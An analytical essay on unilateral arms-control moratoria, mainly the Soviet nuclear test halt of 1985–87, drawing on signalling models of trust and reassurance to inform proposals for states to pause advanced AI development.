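# Unilateral moratoria between rival states: three precedents and what they suggest for AI pauses

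## What a unilateral moratorium is, and the three cases in brief

A unilateral moratorium is a halt to an activity that one state declares and can end on its own, without a treaty. Most examples concern weapons. The state that stops (the mover) leaves its rival free to continue, and the rival's response is hard to predict. The rival's leaders may decide that the mover is less of a threat than they thought, ignore the halt, or use the time to overtake the mover. The same uncertainty applies to proposals for one country to pause development of its most capable AI systems while others continue, and arms control offers precedents.

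Three unilateral moratoria turned out very differently: the Soviet halt to nuclear tests in 1985–87, the 1991 US withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range ones, for battlefield or naval use), and the 2022 US pledge to stop destroying satellites in missile tests.

### Where the term begins and ends

*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study by Bidgood and Revill (2026) for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, uses the wider term "unilateral initiatives" for steps that one state or a group of states takes to reduce or abolish weapons without necessarily demanding anything in return. A moratorium is among the easiest of these to reverse. After Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the United States destroyed its stocks and dismantled or converted the facilities, which made a quick return unlikely. India and Pakistan have simply refrained from nuclear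 tests since 1998. In the study's annex, Rabia Akhtar notes that their restraint has survived repeated crises without a binding test ban.

A treaty binds both sides, normally sets out how each may inspect the other, and takes a long time to conclude. START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that George H.W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in July 1991, took almost ten years of work and allowed seven more for the cuts. Two months later, Bush ordered cuts in tactical nuclear weapons without a treaty. He said in his address that opening talks would only keep the weapons in place while the negotiations dragged on (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). But nothing holds a state that acts without a treaty to its word. Nikita Khrushchev halted Soviet nuclear tests in 1958 and abruptly resumed them three years later. Jack Matlock, a former US ambassador in Moscow, recalled in his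 memoirs that many in Ronald Reagan's administration were determined "never to be taken in again" (quoted in Bidgood and Revill).

A conditional offer has the form "we stop if you stop", and the side that makes it gives up very little until the other accepts. Bush made one in January 1992, when he proposed to cut the number of US nuclear warheads nearly in half if Russia and the other former Soviet republics did the same (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Would Cut Warheads by Half if Ex-Soviets Do So*, 1992). If they had refused, he would not have been bound by that part of his speech.

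A moratorium can be unilateral and still depend partly on what the rival does. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* described a Soviet offer of April 1985 to stop testing on 6 August, with a warning that Moscow might cancel if Washington did not do the same. The statement that the Soviet envoy Safronchuk (1985) sent to the United Nations in *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative* indicates that Gorbachev had by then dropped this condition for the first five months but kept it for anything longer. Soviet diplomats later repeated at the United Nations that any extension past the end of the year depended entirely on the United States, but Gorbachev then extended the halt anyway. Russia's 2019 moratorium on stationing intermediate-range missiles had no end date, but it was also conditional. Moscow would deploy none in a given region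 until American ones appeared there. The moratorium lasted until August 2025.

It is harder to tell a moratorium from the cancellation of a programme that nobody wanted. If a state gives up something its own armed forces were glad to lose, the rival learns little from it. All three cases are open to this suspicion. Reagan told reporters in August 1985 that the Soviet Union had already finished its tests. The US Navy was interested in getting rid of the nuclear cruise missiles on its surface ships before Bush withdrew them. *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift* (Panda and Silverstein, 2022) concedes that the satellite pledge largely formalised what had been US practice since 2008.

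But this suspicion can go too far. Dick Cheney, Bush's secretary of defense, and his staff thought that tactical weapons stationed abroad were essential to protecting allies. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won’t Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn’t* quoted a 1986 letter in which Gorbachev wrote that his country had paid "a certain price" for the test halt, both militarily and economically. He had an interest in saying so, as Reagan did in saying the opposite.

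Bidgood and Revill use the term "reciprocal unilateral" for measures that fall between a lone halt and a treaty. Each side announces its own parallel steps and invites the other to match them, with no binding agreement. Their practical advantage is that the two sides' steps need not be identical. In a treaty negotiation, trading off such differences can take years. In 1991 Bush took US strategic bombers off alert and asked Moscow, as a comparable gesture, to keep its mobile missiles in their garrisons. He also asked the Soviets to destroy nuclear land mines and nuclear warheads for air-defence missiles, which the United States no longer had.

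### Why rivals doubt each other

When a state that feels unsafe buys weapons, builds defences and tests new designs, its rival sees the hardware but has to guess at the motive. Hardware that protects one side can usually hurt the other, so the rival arms too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes for its own safety provoke a response that leaves everyone less safe, even if nobody wanted a war.

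Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles, is a good example. A White House statement of 29 July 1985 presented "possible future strategic defenses for both sides" as part of the way out of nuclear danger (Reagan Library, 1985). Soviet officials, by contrast, prepared a paper for the 1986 Reykjavik summit explaining how limits on nuclear testing could hold back American advantages in directed-energy weapons and "space-based strike systems" (cited in Bidgood and Revill).

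Assurances do not help much, because a hostile state would give the same ones. In his statement of July 1985, Gorbachev said that the Soviet Union did not seek military superiority. American officials could learn almost nothing from this, since a Soviet leadership that did seek superiority was unlikely to say so. Stopping the tests was an act, and a rival can learn more from an act that requires some sacrifice than from a speech.

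But the dilemma also makes stopping risky. The side that stops first cannot be sure of its rival's intentions either, and if the rival is seeking superiority, a halt gives it time. A side that believes it is behind will be especially reluctant to freeze the military balance. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*, Reagan said in August 1985 that the United States would join a permanent test ban only once it could match Moscow militarily. If both sides think they are behind, neither will want to stop when the other does, even if both are acting in good faith.

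### What the mover may want

Whether a halt succeeded depends on what it was for, and movers usually want several things at once.

The most ambitious aim is reassurance, a change in what the rival's leaders believe. Gorbachev told *Time* magazine in September 1985 that he wanted "to break the vicious circle" and get arms talks moving again. A more modest aim is a matching step, which the rival may take for its own reasons without trusting the state that moved first any more than before. Bush explicitly asked for one in 1991. His more immediate worry was the safety of Soviet nuclear weapons after the attempted coup in Moscow that August, and he was ready to go ahead without a Soviet answer.

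A moratorium meant to press a rival is aimed at the legislators, allies and voters who can put pressure on its leaders, rather than at the leaders themselves. In 1986 Gorbachev wrote to the heads of six non-aligned states, and the Los Angeles Times interpreted the letter as an attempt to keep pressing Reagan to join the halt.

Money was also a consideration. Robert Gates, then Bush's deputy national security adviser, recalled the president asking whether the military could do anything to save money, although Bush warned in his address that some of the steps might cost more in the near term. A Soviet official estimated in October 1991 that Gorbachev's cuts in response would save about 11 billion roubles.

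Some leaders who act first want public approval. According to Bidgood and Revill, Nixon had little to say about the biological weapons treaty that followed his renunciation but wanted to appear as a man of peace. Critics assumed Gorbachev had a similar motive. The Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution* dismissed his halt to nuclear testing as a political effort to embarrass the United States on the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima.

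A state that moves first may also hope to establish a norm, a rule of conduct adopted by enough other states that even holdouts face consequences for breaking it. For example, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, called on all nations to join the satellite pledge. A norm can grow for years without the main rival, so this aim depends least on what the rival does first.

These aims conflict, because a leader who wants credit will announce the halt loudly, and a loud announcement makes the rival suspect a stunt. Bidgood and Revill therefore advise states that want to rebuild trust to raise the move privately before announcing it. Gorbachev gave Washington a day's notice in 1985. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1991), Gorbachev had already received a letter from Bush when the two spoke on the morning of Bush's announcement. Bush went on television that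 evening. The notice was short in both cases, but Gorbachev had at least been able to discuss the American plan with his defence and foreign ministries.

Because a unilateral moratorium can have many aims, people may be tempted to judge it afterwards by whichever one makes it look best. The Soviet test halt failed as a bid for a joint moratorium, since the United States carried out more than 20 tests while it lasted, but its defenders can correctly point to better relations later on. It helps to ask which result a state wanted when it began its pause.

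### The three cases

Gorbachev announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests less than five months after taking office, when the superpowers deeply mistrusted each other. The halt lasted about 19 months, and the United States never joined.

Bush announced the 1991 withdrawals when the Cold War was nearly over and the Soviet Union had begun to break apart. Gorbachev responded with his own list, and Boris Yeltsin, his successor, added to it in January 1992.

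The satellite pledge concerns missiles launched from Earth that smash their target into debris, which can stay in orbit for decades. Other states took up the idea at the United Nations, but Russia and China have not made the pledge.

| | Soviet nuclear test halt | US nuclear withdrawals | US anti-satellite pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | 29 July 1985; in force from 6 August 1985 to February 1987 | 27 September 1991 | 18 April 2022 |
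| **Mover** | Soviet Union | United States | United States |
| **What stopped** | All Soviet nuclear explosions | Ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons (for destruction); tactical nuclear weapons aboard ships and attack submarines; bomber alert; several missile programmes | Destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles |
| **Conditional?** | Not until 1 January 1986; after that on US restraint, though Moscow extended it without any | No, but with a request for matching steps | No, but with a call on all nations to join |
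| **Rival's first answer** | No halt; on 29 July 1985, an invitation to Soviet experts to measure a US test in Nevada | Gorbachev's parallel list, 5 October 1991 | Negative from Russia and China |

The last entry in the bottom row has the weakest support. It comes from Tong Zhao, who calls the Russian and Chinese responses negative in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study but does not describe what either government said. The 1991 package in the middle column fits the word "moratorium" only loosely, because a president cannot reverse the destruction of a warhead. Part of the package remained reversible, though, because Bush had the surviving warheads put into central storage, where the United States could reach them in a crisis.

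### What to ask of each case

Four questions apply to every case: what the halting state gave up, what its rival could verify, how the rival interpreted the halt, and what happened next.

How much a state gives up in a unilateral moratorium depends on what it would otherwise have done. A state with a full schedule of tests gives up much more by halting than one that has just completed its programme. Outsiders rarely see the schedule. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Await U.S. Reply on A-Tests* (1985) reports that when a journalist asked a Soviet general in August 1985 how many tests his side had planned for the next five months, he declined to answer.

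Verification is how the rival checks that the mover is keeping to its restraint. Treaties often provide for inspectors, but with a unilateral halt the rival normally has only its "national technical means", its own satellites, seismographs and other sensors, which detect some activities better than others. Seismographs in the 1980s could miss small underground explosions, and US officials objected to test bans because, they said, compliance was hard to verify. A shattered satellite is much easier to detect. The mover can also volunteer evidence, which Bidgood and Revill call "demonstrative verification". The United States invited Soviet officials to visit its former biological weapons sites, but even that did not persuade everyone in Moscow.

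The rival's reading means what its officials concluded about the mover's aims, and private papers are better evidence of this than press statements. Declassified memoranda and Reagan's diary document American thinking in 1985 fairly fully. The diary of Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, records that in 1991 many senior Soviet political and military figures doubted that the American proposal was genuine and needed persuading. The reciprocal cuts still went ahead, so a rival may match a move even when many of its own officials are suspicious of it.

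It is hard to show how much the moratoria contributed to the agreements that followed. The Biological Weapons Convention came almost two and a half years after Nixon's renunciation. The United States and the Soviet Union ratified two older treaties limiting nuclear tests in 1990, more than three years after Gorbachev's halt had ended, and relations between them had been transformed in the meantime. Bidgood and Revill think that the halt helped to lay the groundwork for those ratifications. They may well be right, but the dates alone are not enough to show it. That requires evidence that the halt led people to do something they would not otherwise have done.

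## How giving something up can change a rival's mind

A halt can change what a rival's leaders do by changing what they believe about the state that halted. At first they do not know whether that state is sincere, meaning it wants both sides to stop and will keep to its halt if the rival joins, or exploitative, meaning it wants only the rival to stop and will resume when that is to its advantage. Either kind would promise peace, so the leaders have to judge how likely each would have been to halt.

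### From a halt to a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, turns this into arithmetic:

q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

- p is the rival's belief, before the halt, that the mover is sincere.
- a is the probability that a sincere state would halt.
- b is the probability that an exploitative state would halt.
- q is the rival's belief that the mover is sincere, now that it has halted.

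Suppose a rival thinks the mover has a 0.3 chance of being sincere (p) and that a sincere state would halt with probability 0.6 (a). The second figure is below 1 because even a sincere state may find a halt too risky. Suppose also that halting sacrifices little, and that the rival thinks an exploitative state would halt with probability 0.3. Out of 1,000 possible movers, 300 are sincere and 180 of those halt, while 700 are exploitative and 210 of those halt. The rival has just seen the mover halt, so the mover is one of these 390, and the chance that it is sincere is 180 in 390, or about 0.46.

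If a halt would harm an exploitative state so much that it would halt with a probability of only 0.03, then 21 of the 700 exploitative states would halt. Of the 201 states that halt in total, 180 would be sincere, so the chance that a halting state is sincere rises to about 0.90.

Whether the rival stops too depends on what it stands to gain or lose by doing so. Suppose that, compared with carrying on, matching a sincere mover gains the rival 2 and matching an exploitative one loses it 4. If q is the probability the rival assigns to the mover being sincere, matching is better on average when 2q is greater than 4(1 − q), or when q is above two-thirds. Only the halt that gives up a lot raises q above that threshold, but the halt that gives up little still raises it by half. A rival that carries on testing may therefore trust the mover more than it did before, and an observer who looks only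 at the rival's conduct would miss this.

With these numbers, b has to be below about 0.13 for the rival to match. The rival's starting belief, p, also matters a great deal. If p is 0.1, the halt that gives up more raises the belief to 0.69, which is barely enough for the rival to match. If p is 0.05, the same halt raises it to only 0.51, and the rival carries on.

The b in the formula is the rival's own estimate, which may differ greatly from the mover's. A state can give up a valuable programme, but if the rival's intelligence services think the programme was finished anyway, they will set b close to a. When the two are equal, the rival's belief does not change. Reagan made this kind of claim when he said the Soviet Union had already finished its tests. A rival that overrates a programme will change its belief too much when the programme stops.

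Secrecy also affects b. If an exploitative state could keep testing without being caught, it would give up very little by announcing a halt, so the rival should set b high no matter how valuable the tests are.

In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) points out that a credible signal has to be harmful for an exploitative state to send but could in principle be harmless for a sincere one. The steps that states normally use to reassure each other harm both. A state that cuts its forces is more exposed to its rival and to third countries, whatever its intentions. Some sincere states will hold back for this reason, which lowers *a* and makes it easier for exploitative states to pass as sincere but cautious.

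### When the mover pays

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished between two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive up front, such as mobilising troops, so that the money is spent whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by making a commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for only if they break it.

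Sunk costs come early and do not depend on what the sender does afterwards, while the costs of tied hands come late and do depend on it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) points out that two other combinations are possible and calls them instalment costs and reducible costs.

| Kind of cost | When the mover pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | Example for a weapons halt |
|---|---|---|---|
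| Sunk | At the start | No | Scrapping missiles that were expensive to build |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the mover pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that voters or allies would punish a leader for breaking |
| Instalment | Later, bit by bit | No, as long as the commitment stands | New weapon designs that go untested while the halt lasts |
| Reducible | At the start | Yes, the mover recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Converting a weapons plant to civilian production |

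*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies these four kinds of cost to AI policy. It defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down. That definition fits tied hands well but the scrapped missiles poorly, because they are gone whether or not the sender backs down.

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. In a moratorium, instalment costs usually make up the largest part, because the mover gives up almost nothing on the day of the announcement and the cost grows with each test it forgoes. Quek adds that the sender may stop incurring some instalment costs, and that these may then need tied hands to support them. This plainly applies to a moratorium, which the mover can end at will.

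The rival's belief that the mover is sincere should therefore rise gradually as the halt goes on. Suppose an exploitative state would be as likely as a sincere one to announce a halt, but only half as likely to renew it each time. A rival that initially put the probability of sincerity at 0.3 would not change its estimate after the announcement. It would raise the estimate to 0.46 after one renewal, 0.63 after two and 0.77 after three, which is above the level at which it should match the halt. This requires the rival to keep watching through the third renewal and to believe that the mover still has something to test.

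Leaders can tie their hands by making public commitments they would be punished for breaking, but this works less well for a halt than for a threat. Yoder argues that voters punish leaders more readily for looking weak than for abandoning a concession to an adversary, particularly if the voters are hawkish. A president who resumes testing may even gain support at home. Foreign governments can punish a state that ends its halt, but only if that state needs them and they can turn to another state instead.

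A state's aims can also change after it has shown restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries about advanced AI, calls this the type-shift problem. The standard models treat a state's aims as fixed, but a new government may have different aims, and people can change their minds once they have more power. American officials who came to trust Gorbachev still had reason to wonder who would follow him. Sunk costs are less vulnerable to this problem, because a successor who inherits scrapped missiles would have to build new ones to rearm.

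### How large a concession has to be

The example above assumed that b could be 0.3 or 0.03. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a model of where such numbers come from. In it, two states meet twice, first over a smaller matter and then over the main one, and neither knows the other's aims. Each time, both decide simultaneously whether to restrain themselves or carry on.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out the game's payoffs. A sincere state gets 2 if both sides show restraint and 1 if it carries on while the other stops. For an exploitative state, these two payoffs are swapped. Either kind gets 0 if both carry on and −1 if it alone stops. Payoffs in the first meeting are multiplied by α, the value of the opening concession relative to the main issue. Each side assigns probability t to the other being sincere.

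An exploitative state can pretend to be sincere by showing restraint in the first meeting. This lowers its payoff by α, whichever kind of state it faces. With probability t, it fools a sincere opponent into stopping in the second meeting, which raises its payoff by 2. Pretending therefore lowers its expected payoff if α is greater than 2t.

A sincere state has a different sum to do. If it opens with restraint and the other side is sincere too, it is better off by α + 2, because the two can then cooperate on the main issue. If the other side is exploitative, it loses α. It will take the risk as long as t(α + 2) is greater than (1 − t)α, or in other words as long as α is below 2t / (1 − 2t). (There is no upper limit if t is a half or more.)

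When the concession's size falls between the two limits, sincere states make it and exploitative ones do not. If t is 0.3, the opening concession has to be worth between 0.6 and 1.5 times the main issue. If t is 0.1, the range is 0.2 to 0.25. Kydd's main result is that the range never closes completely. He wrote in 2005 that sincere states can find a way to cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with" (quoted in Yoder and Haynes).

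Less trust calls for a smaller first step because the distrust in this game is mutual. An exploitative state that expects its rival to be exploitative too sees little chance of exploiting it later, so even a small sacrifice is enough to deter it from pretending to be trustworthy.

Kydd gave the general condition in an earlier article, *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), which also discussed Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West. Trustworthy states must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The game above meets this condition because being taken advantage of hurts both kinds of state equally, but only an exploitative state gives up a chance to take advantage of its rival when it shows restraint.

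The range gets very narrow when trust is low, which is when states most need it. At t = 0.1, exploitative states would also make a concession worth 0.15 of the main issue, while a concession worth 0.3 is too dangerous for a sincere state. To stay within the range, a government would have to measure its rival's trust and the value of its own concession more precisely than any intelligence service can. Real concessions also come in fixed sizes. A navy can take nuclear weapons off its ships or leave them aboard, and there may be no option in between.

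Offensive realists, who hold that states have to assume the worst about each other, go further and argue that a concession of the right size rarely exists. Yoder and Haynes call this objection the "Goldilocks problem". If states feel insecure, any concession large enough to convince a rival would leave the state making it too exposed. But hostile states will also make the concession when exploitation is difficult, so the rival learns nothing from it. Kydd's argument is logically stronger, at least within his model, but Yoder and Haynes found in laboratory games that low initial trust hindered reassurance far more than he predicted.

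### Osgood's alternative

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, had come to the idea of unilateral concessions decades earlier through different reasoning. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk he gave to Tocsin, a group at Harvard. Osgood argued that the great powers were set up to respond to each other's moves, and that the habit that drove the arms build-up could also reverse it.

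Charles Osgood set out the full scheme in 1962 as graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One state announces each step in advance and invites its rival to respond. It then carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. If not, the first state continues for some time anyway. Throughout, it keeps enough military strength to deter an attack.

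According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*, Osgood wanted steps small and reversible enough to be safe, yet large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something had changed. This matches the range in Kydd's model. The article presents John F. Kennedy's 1963 halt to nuclear testing as a success for the method, because the Soviet Union reciprocated and the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed. But signalling theory could also explain this case, so it does little to decide between the two accounts.

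But they disagree on other points, starting with what small steps can achieve. If an exploitative state would take a step just as readily as a sincere one, then by Bayes' rule the step is no evidence of sincerity, and neither are ten such steps. Osgood expected small steps to add up as the rival got used to responding. Both can be right if each new step is one that some exploitative states would not take, as with the renewals above. But if a state willing to fake the first step would fake them all, the later steps add no evidence.

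Kydd and Osgood also give different advice to a state whose rival does not respond to its restraint. In Kydd's game, a sincere state that shows restraint and sees its rival carry on concludes that the rival is exploitative, and stops holding back. Osgood advises the state to continue its restraint. His advice makes more sense if the rival is slow or divided than if it is hostile, but it can be hard to tell the difference from outside for a long time.

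The sharpest disagreement is over whether the rival has to trust the state that moves first. Osgood relied on a rival that reciprocates restraint. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity*, a more recent modelling paper, shows that a rival that reliably does so gives even hostile states a good reason to show restraint, so it gets more cooperation but learns less about their aims.

A rival can reasonably match a mover it does not trust if it has little to lose. In the worked example, the rival lost 4 by matching an exploitative mover, so it had to be more than two-thirds confident that the mover was not exploitative. If a secure deterrent of its own cut that loss to 1, the threshold would fall to one-third, and the halt that required little sacrifice would be enough to persuade it. Making the steps smaller would not lower the threshold, because it shrinks the gain and the loss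 in proportion.

The historical cases can help test these two theories. If signalling theory is right, records should show that the rival's officials changed their minds about the state that moved first before they matched its step. If Osgood is right, they may have matched the step while still suspicious, and trusted the other state later or never.

The theories also disagree about reversibility. Osgood wanted the state that moves first to be able to step back if its rival took advantage. Bidgood and Revill advise states that hope their rival will reciprocate to choose measures that require sacrifice and are difficult to reverse, because these show a genuine interest in arms control. A state cannot fully follow both pieces of advice, because a halt that is easier to reverse is safer but gives the rival less evidence of that interest.

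### Why a rival may not be convinced

A determined sceptic can explain away any gesture. The rival's officials choose the value of b in Bayes' rule, and an official who thinks the mover cunning enough can always raise it after the event. Even a large concession can then be dismissed as an elaborate trick. Bidgood and Revill note that governments have dismissed several past offers as propaganda meant to "delude world public opinion". A historian can more usefully ask whether the officials had said in advance what would persuade them, and whether they changed that standard when the concession came.

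Offensive realists consider this kind of suspicion prudent. Yoder and Haynes reply that if exploitative states are less likely to halt than sincere ones, a rational leader must treat a halt as at least slight evidence of sincerity. They accept, however, that real leaders may wrongly discount this evidence.

Sometimes the suspicion is justified even in Kydd's model. His result depends on the later prize being in proportion to the earlier one. Suppose an exploitative state expects to become much stronger, so taking advantage of the rival later would be worth 6 to it instead of 2. With t at 0.3, it would now pretend to be sincere for any concession worth less than 1.8 times the main issue. A sincere state will not risk more than 1.5 times, so it can no longer offer a concession that an exploitative state would refuse to match. Yoder argues more generally that rising powers find it hard to reassure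 anyone, because they have good reason to behave well until they are stronger. His example is China in the early 2000s, when American observers knew that a patient challenger would also have cooperated with the existing order.

I find the other common objection harder to answer in theory. A state may halt because it is weak or short of money, so the rival may attribute the halt to poverty rather than goodwill. In the worked example, the expensive halt raised the rival's belief that the mover was sincere to 0.90. If the rival also thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the mover, whatever its aims, can no longer afford the programme and will have to stop, the probability of a halt rises from 0.6 to 0.7 for a sincere state and from 0.03 to about 0.27 for an exploitative one. The halt then raises the rival's belief to only a little over a half, and the rival should not match it.

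A rival that sees the halt as weakness may also press harder, because it believes pressure caused the halt. The state that halted can try to show that it could have afforded to continue, but this means revealing budgets and plans that governments usually keep secret. Otherwise, the best evidence is a halt that continues after that state's finances have recovered, which the rival may have to wait years to see.

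## Trying to persuade the rival's leaders: the Soviet nuclear test halt of 1985–87

On 10 June 1985, three months after becoming Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to Ronald Reagan and asked him to join in halting nuclear tests. US–Soviet relations were recovering from a dangerous low in 1983, when talks on nuclear missiles broke down and fear of war grew. New talks on nuclear and space weapons had opened in Geneva in March 1985, but progress was slow.

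### From a private letter to a public halt

Gorbachev devoted one paragraph of a long letter to nuclear testing. He proposed that the two countries bring into force two unratified treaties, from 1974 and 1976, that limited the size of underground explosions. He also proposed that they resume talks with Britain on a complete ban and, in the meantime, stop all nuclear explosions "as soon as possible". The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered the letter to the US secretary of state, George Shultz. Shultz wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan* that at first glance it contained nothing "particularly new".

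Much more of the letter was about the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme. Gorbachev argued that weapons in space could be used for a disarming first strike, whatever American officials said their purpose was. He wrote of the American assurances that "neither side can or will rely on assurances of good intentions" on matters of national security. Reagan's officials could have made the same objection to Gorbachev's own assurances.

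Washington had rejected a test halt before Gorbachev took office. According to the Los Angeles Times, an American campaign group proposed one to the US government, and John Chain of the State Department turned it down "on behalf of the President" on 31 December 1984. Chain doubted that anyone could verify a test ban and said testing helped keep the US deterrent credible. The group then wrote to Moscow, and in April 1985 Dobrynin brought it the Soviet reply, the conditional offer to stop testing on 6 August.

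Reagan did not answer the June letter quickly. On 18 July, Jack Matlock, then the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, noted that Reagan still owed replies to two of Gorbachev's letters, including this one (Matlock 1985, *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev*).

Ten days later Gorbachev wrote again, this time to say he would stop nuclear testing without waiting for Reagan. The letter reached Washington on 28 July. The Soviet news agency TASS published his statement the next day, and Soviet television broadcast it. The halt was to begin on 6 August.

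### Nineteen months and four renewals

The United States carried on testing, and Gorbachev renewed the halt four times.

| Date | How Gorbachev announced it | What he promised or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| July 1985 | Letter to Reagan, then TASS and television a day later | No tests until 1 January 1986, or for longer if the United States stopped too |
| January 1986 | Letter to Reagan | A renewal, as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 |
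| 14 May 1986 | Television address on the Chernobyl accident | A renewal until 6 August 1986 |
| 18 August 1986 | Television address on the halt itself | A renewal until 1 January 1987, and a test ban to be signed at a summit that year |
| January 1987 | Message to the UN Secretary-General | A last renewal, which ended after the US test in February |

Bidgood and Revill point out that some scholars leave the May renewal out of their chronologies. It was easy to miss because Gorbachev announced it in a speech about a nuclear disaster. The halt formally expired on 6 August and he did not extend it until the 18th, so for twelve days the Soviet Union refrained from testing without having promised to.

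Over the 19 months, the United States carried out more than 20 tests. Gorbachev said in his August 1986 address that 18 had taken place in the first year, three of them unannounced. He also accused the Americans of timing their tests to coincide with his statements.

The Soviet Union resumed testing after the American test of February 1987. The condition attached to any extension allowed this, and Gorbachev had already kept the halt going more than a year longer than he first promised.

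### What Moscow gave up

How much the Soviet Union gave up by halting its tests is harder to establish, partly because less has emerged from Soviet archives about the halt's origins than from American ones about the response. One reason to think it gave up little is that it had few new missiles on the way, and so probably fewer new warheads to test. Moscow had begun to modernise its long-range forces in the late 1970s, and by 1985 the work had slowed considerably. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces whom Bidgood and Revill cite, counts only one new programme begun in the 1980s, the R-36M2, a version of the heavy missile known in the West as the SS-18.

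American officials went further and claimed that Moscow had rushed through its tests just before the halt. Some believed that it had carried out an abnormally large number. Reagan's staff wrote more cautiously of "an apparent acceleration" in Soviet testing in a draft reply to Gorbachev (Reagan Library, *CHRON August 1985 (4)* folder).

Moscow had the opportunity to test early, because in April it had named 6 August as a possible starting date. That gave its weapons laboratories more than three months to bring forward their most urgent tests. But a burst of early testing could make up for only part of the halt. Even if the laboratories had fitted a full year's tests into the first seven months of 1985, the halt would have set back their testing from January 1986, with about 14 months still to go. They could not have tested designs they had not yet drawn up or corrected faults they had not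 yet found.

If the Soviets had finished their tests, as Reagan claimed, they had no military reason to start again in 1987. He also told reporters that a joint halt would leave the United States unable to catch up. But a halt by the Soviet Union alone gave the Americans time to catch up.

The best evidence that the halt was costly comes from a US government analysis of 20 August 1986, two days after Gorbachev's television address. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign media for the US government, prepared it, and a copy is in the Reagan Library's *USSR* folder of papers on Gorbachev's speeches. The analysts had collected several signs of unease in Moscow:

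- In May, the commentator Alexander Bovin said on Soviet television that extending the halt was politically right, but that he was "not very sure that our military comrades are happy about it".
- In June, General Nikolai Chervov, who spoke for the General Staff on arms control, told Budapest radio that a side that stops testing "falls significantly behind" one that continues. He thought the political benefits were worth the military and economic damage.
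- In August, Vadim Zagladin, a senior official in the Communist Party's international department, told a Prague newspaper that the halt was a "risky step" because it weakened the defences of the side that had stopped.

Chervov and Zagladin were speaking to foreign audiences, and a government that wants credit for a sacrifice has good reason to publicize it. That explains less well what Gorbachev told his own people. In the August address he said the decision had been hard. He acknowledged "justified" alarm in letters from Soviet citizens, who asked whether their country was becoming less secure while nuclear tests continued in Nevada. He had offered similar reassurance on television in March.

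The day after the August address, the party leadership summoned senior media and propaganda officials to the Central Committee and told them how to present the decision. The leaders listed as present dealt mainly with domestic affairs. The two party secretaries most involved in relations with the West, Dobrynin and Alexander Yakovlev, were apparently not there. The analysts took this as a sign that the extension may have been controversial at home and that Gorbachev might be under pressure to resume testing. They called this only a possibility, because they worked from broadcasts and newspapers and had no access to the Politburo's discussions.

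Some American officials also tended to see Gorbachev as short of money. On 12 August 1985, less than a week into the halt, Matlock wrote in a memo in the Reagan Library folder that Gorbachev's real dilemma was whether he could afford an unusually large increase in military spending without endangering an already weak economy. Matlock did not connect this to the test halt, but a reader who did could have taken the halt as a way to save money. The Soviet officials who spoke about the halt in 1986 did not present it as a saving. Chervov listed its economic effect as a loss, and Gorbachev insisted that his proposals were "dictated not by weakness".

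On balance, Moscow probably lost little in the first five months. It had few new missiles under way, plenty of warning of the date and much publicity to gain. The loss grew in 1986, as American testing continued and any Soviet tests done early covered less and less of the halt. Quantifying that loss would require knowing which tests the laboratories wanted to carry out.

### How Washington read it

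Reagan's advisers quickly concluded that the halt was a stunt. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, used the phrase "grandstand call" in a memorandum of 13 August 1985. Reagan also seems to have regarded the halt largely as propaganda.

Gorbachev created much of this impression by making the offer public at the same time as he delivered it officially. Matlock later called this "typical Soviet procedure when no agreement is expected" (quoted in Bidgood and Revill). Reagan's staff made the same complaint in their draft reply to Gorbachev, which had the president say he had learned of the public announcement with "regret and some surprise".

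This was a reasonable inference from Soviet habits, but it overlooked Gorbachev's private proposal for a joint halt seven weeks earlier, which the White House had still not answered by mid-July. Only the decision to go first came with a single day's notice. A leader whose private proposal had gone unanswered might well have gone public even if he wanted an agreement.

Many officials also remembered Khrushchev's 1958 test halt, which the United States had joined before he ended it in 1961, and distrusted any new moratorium without verification.

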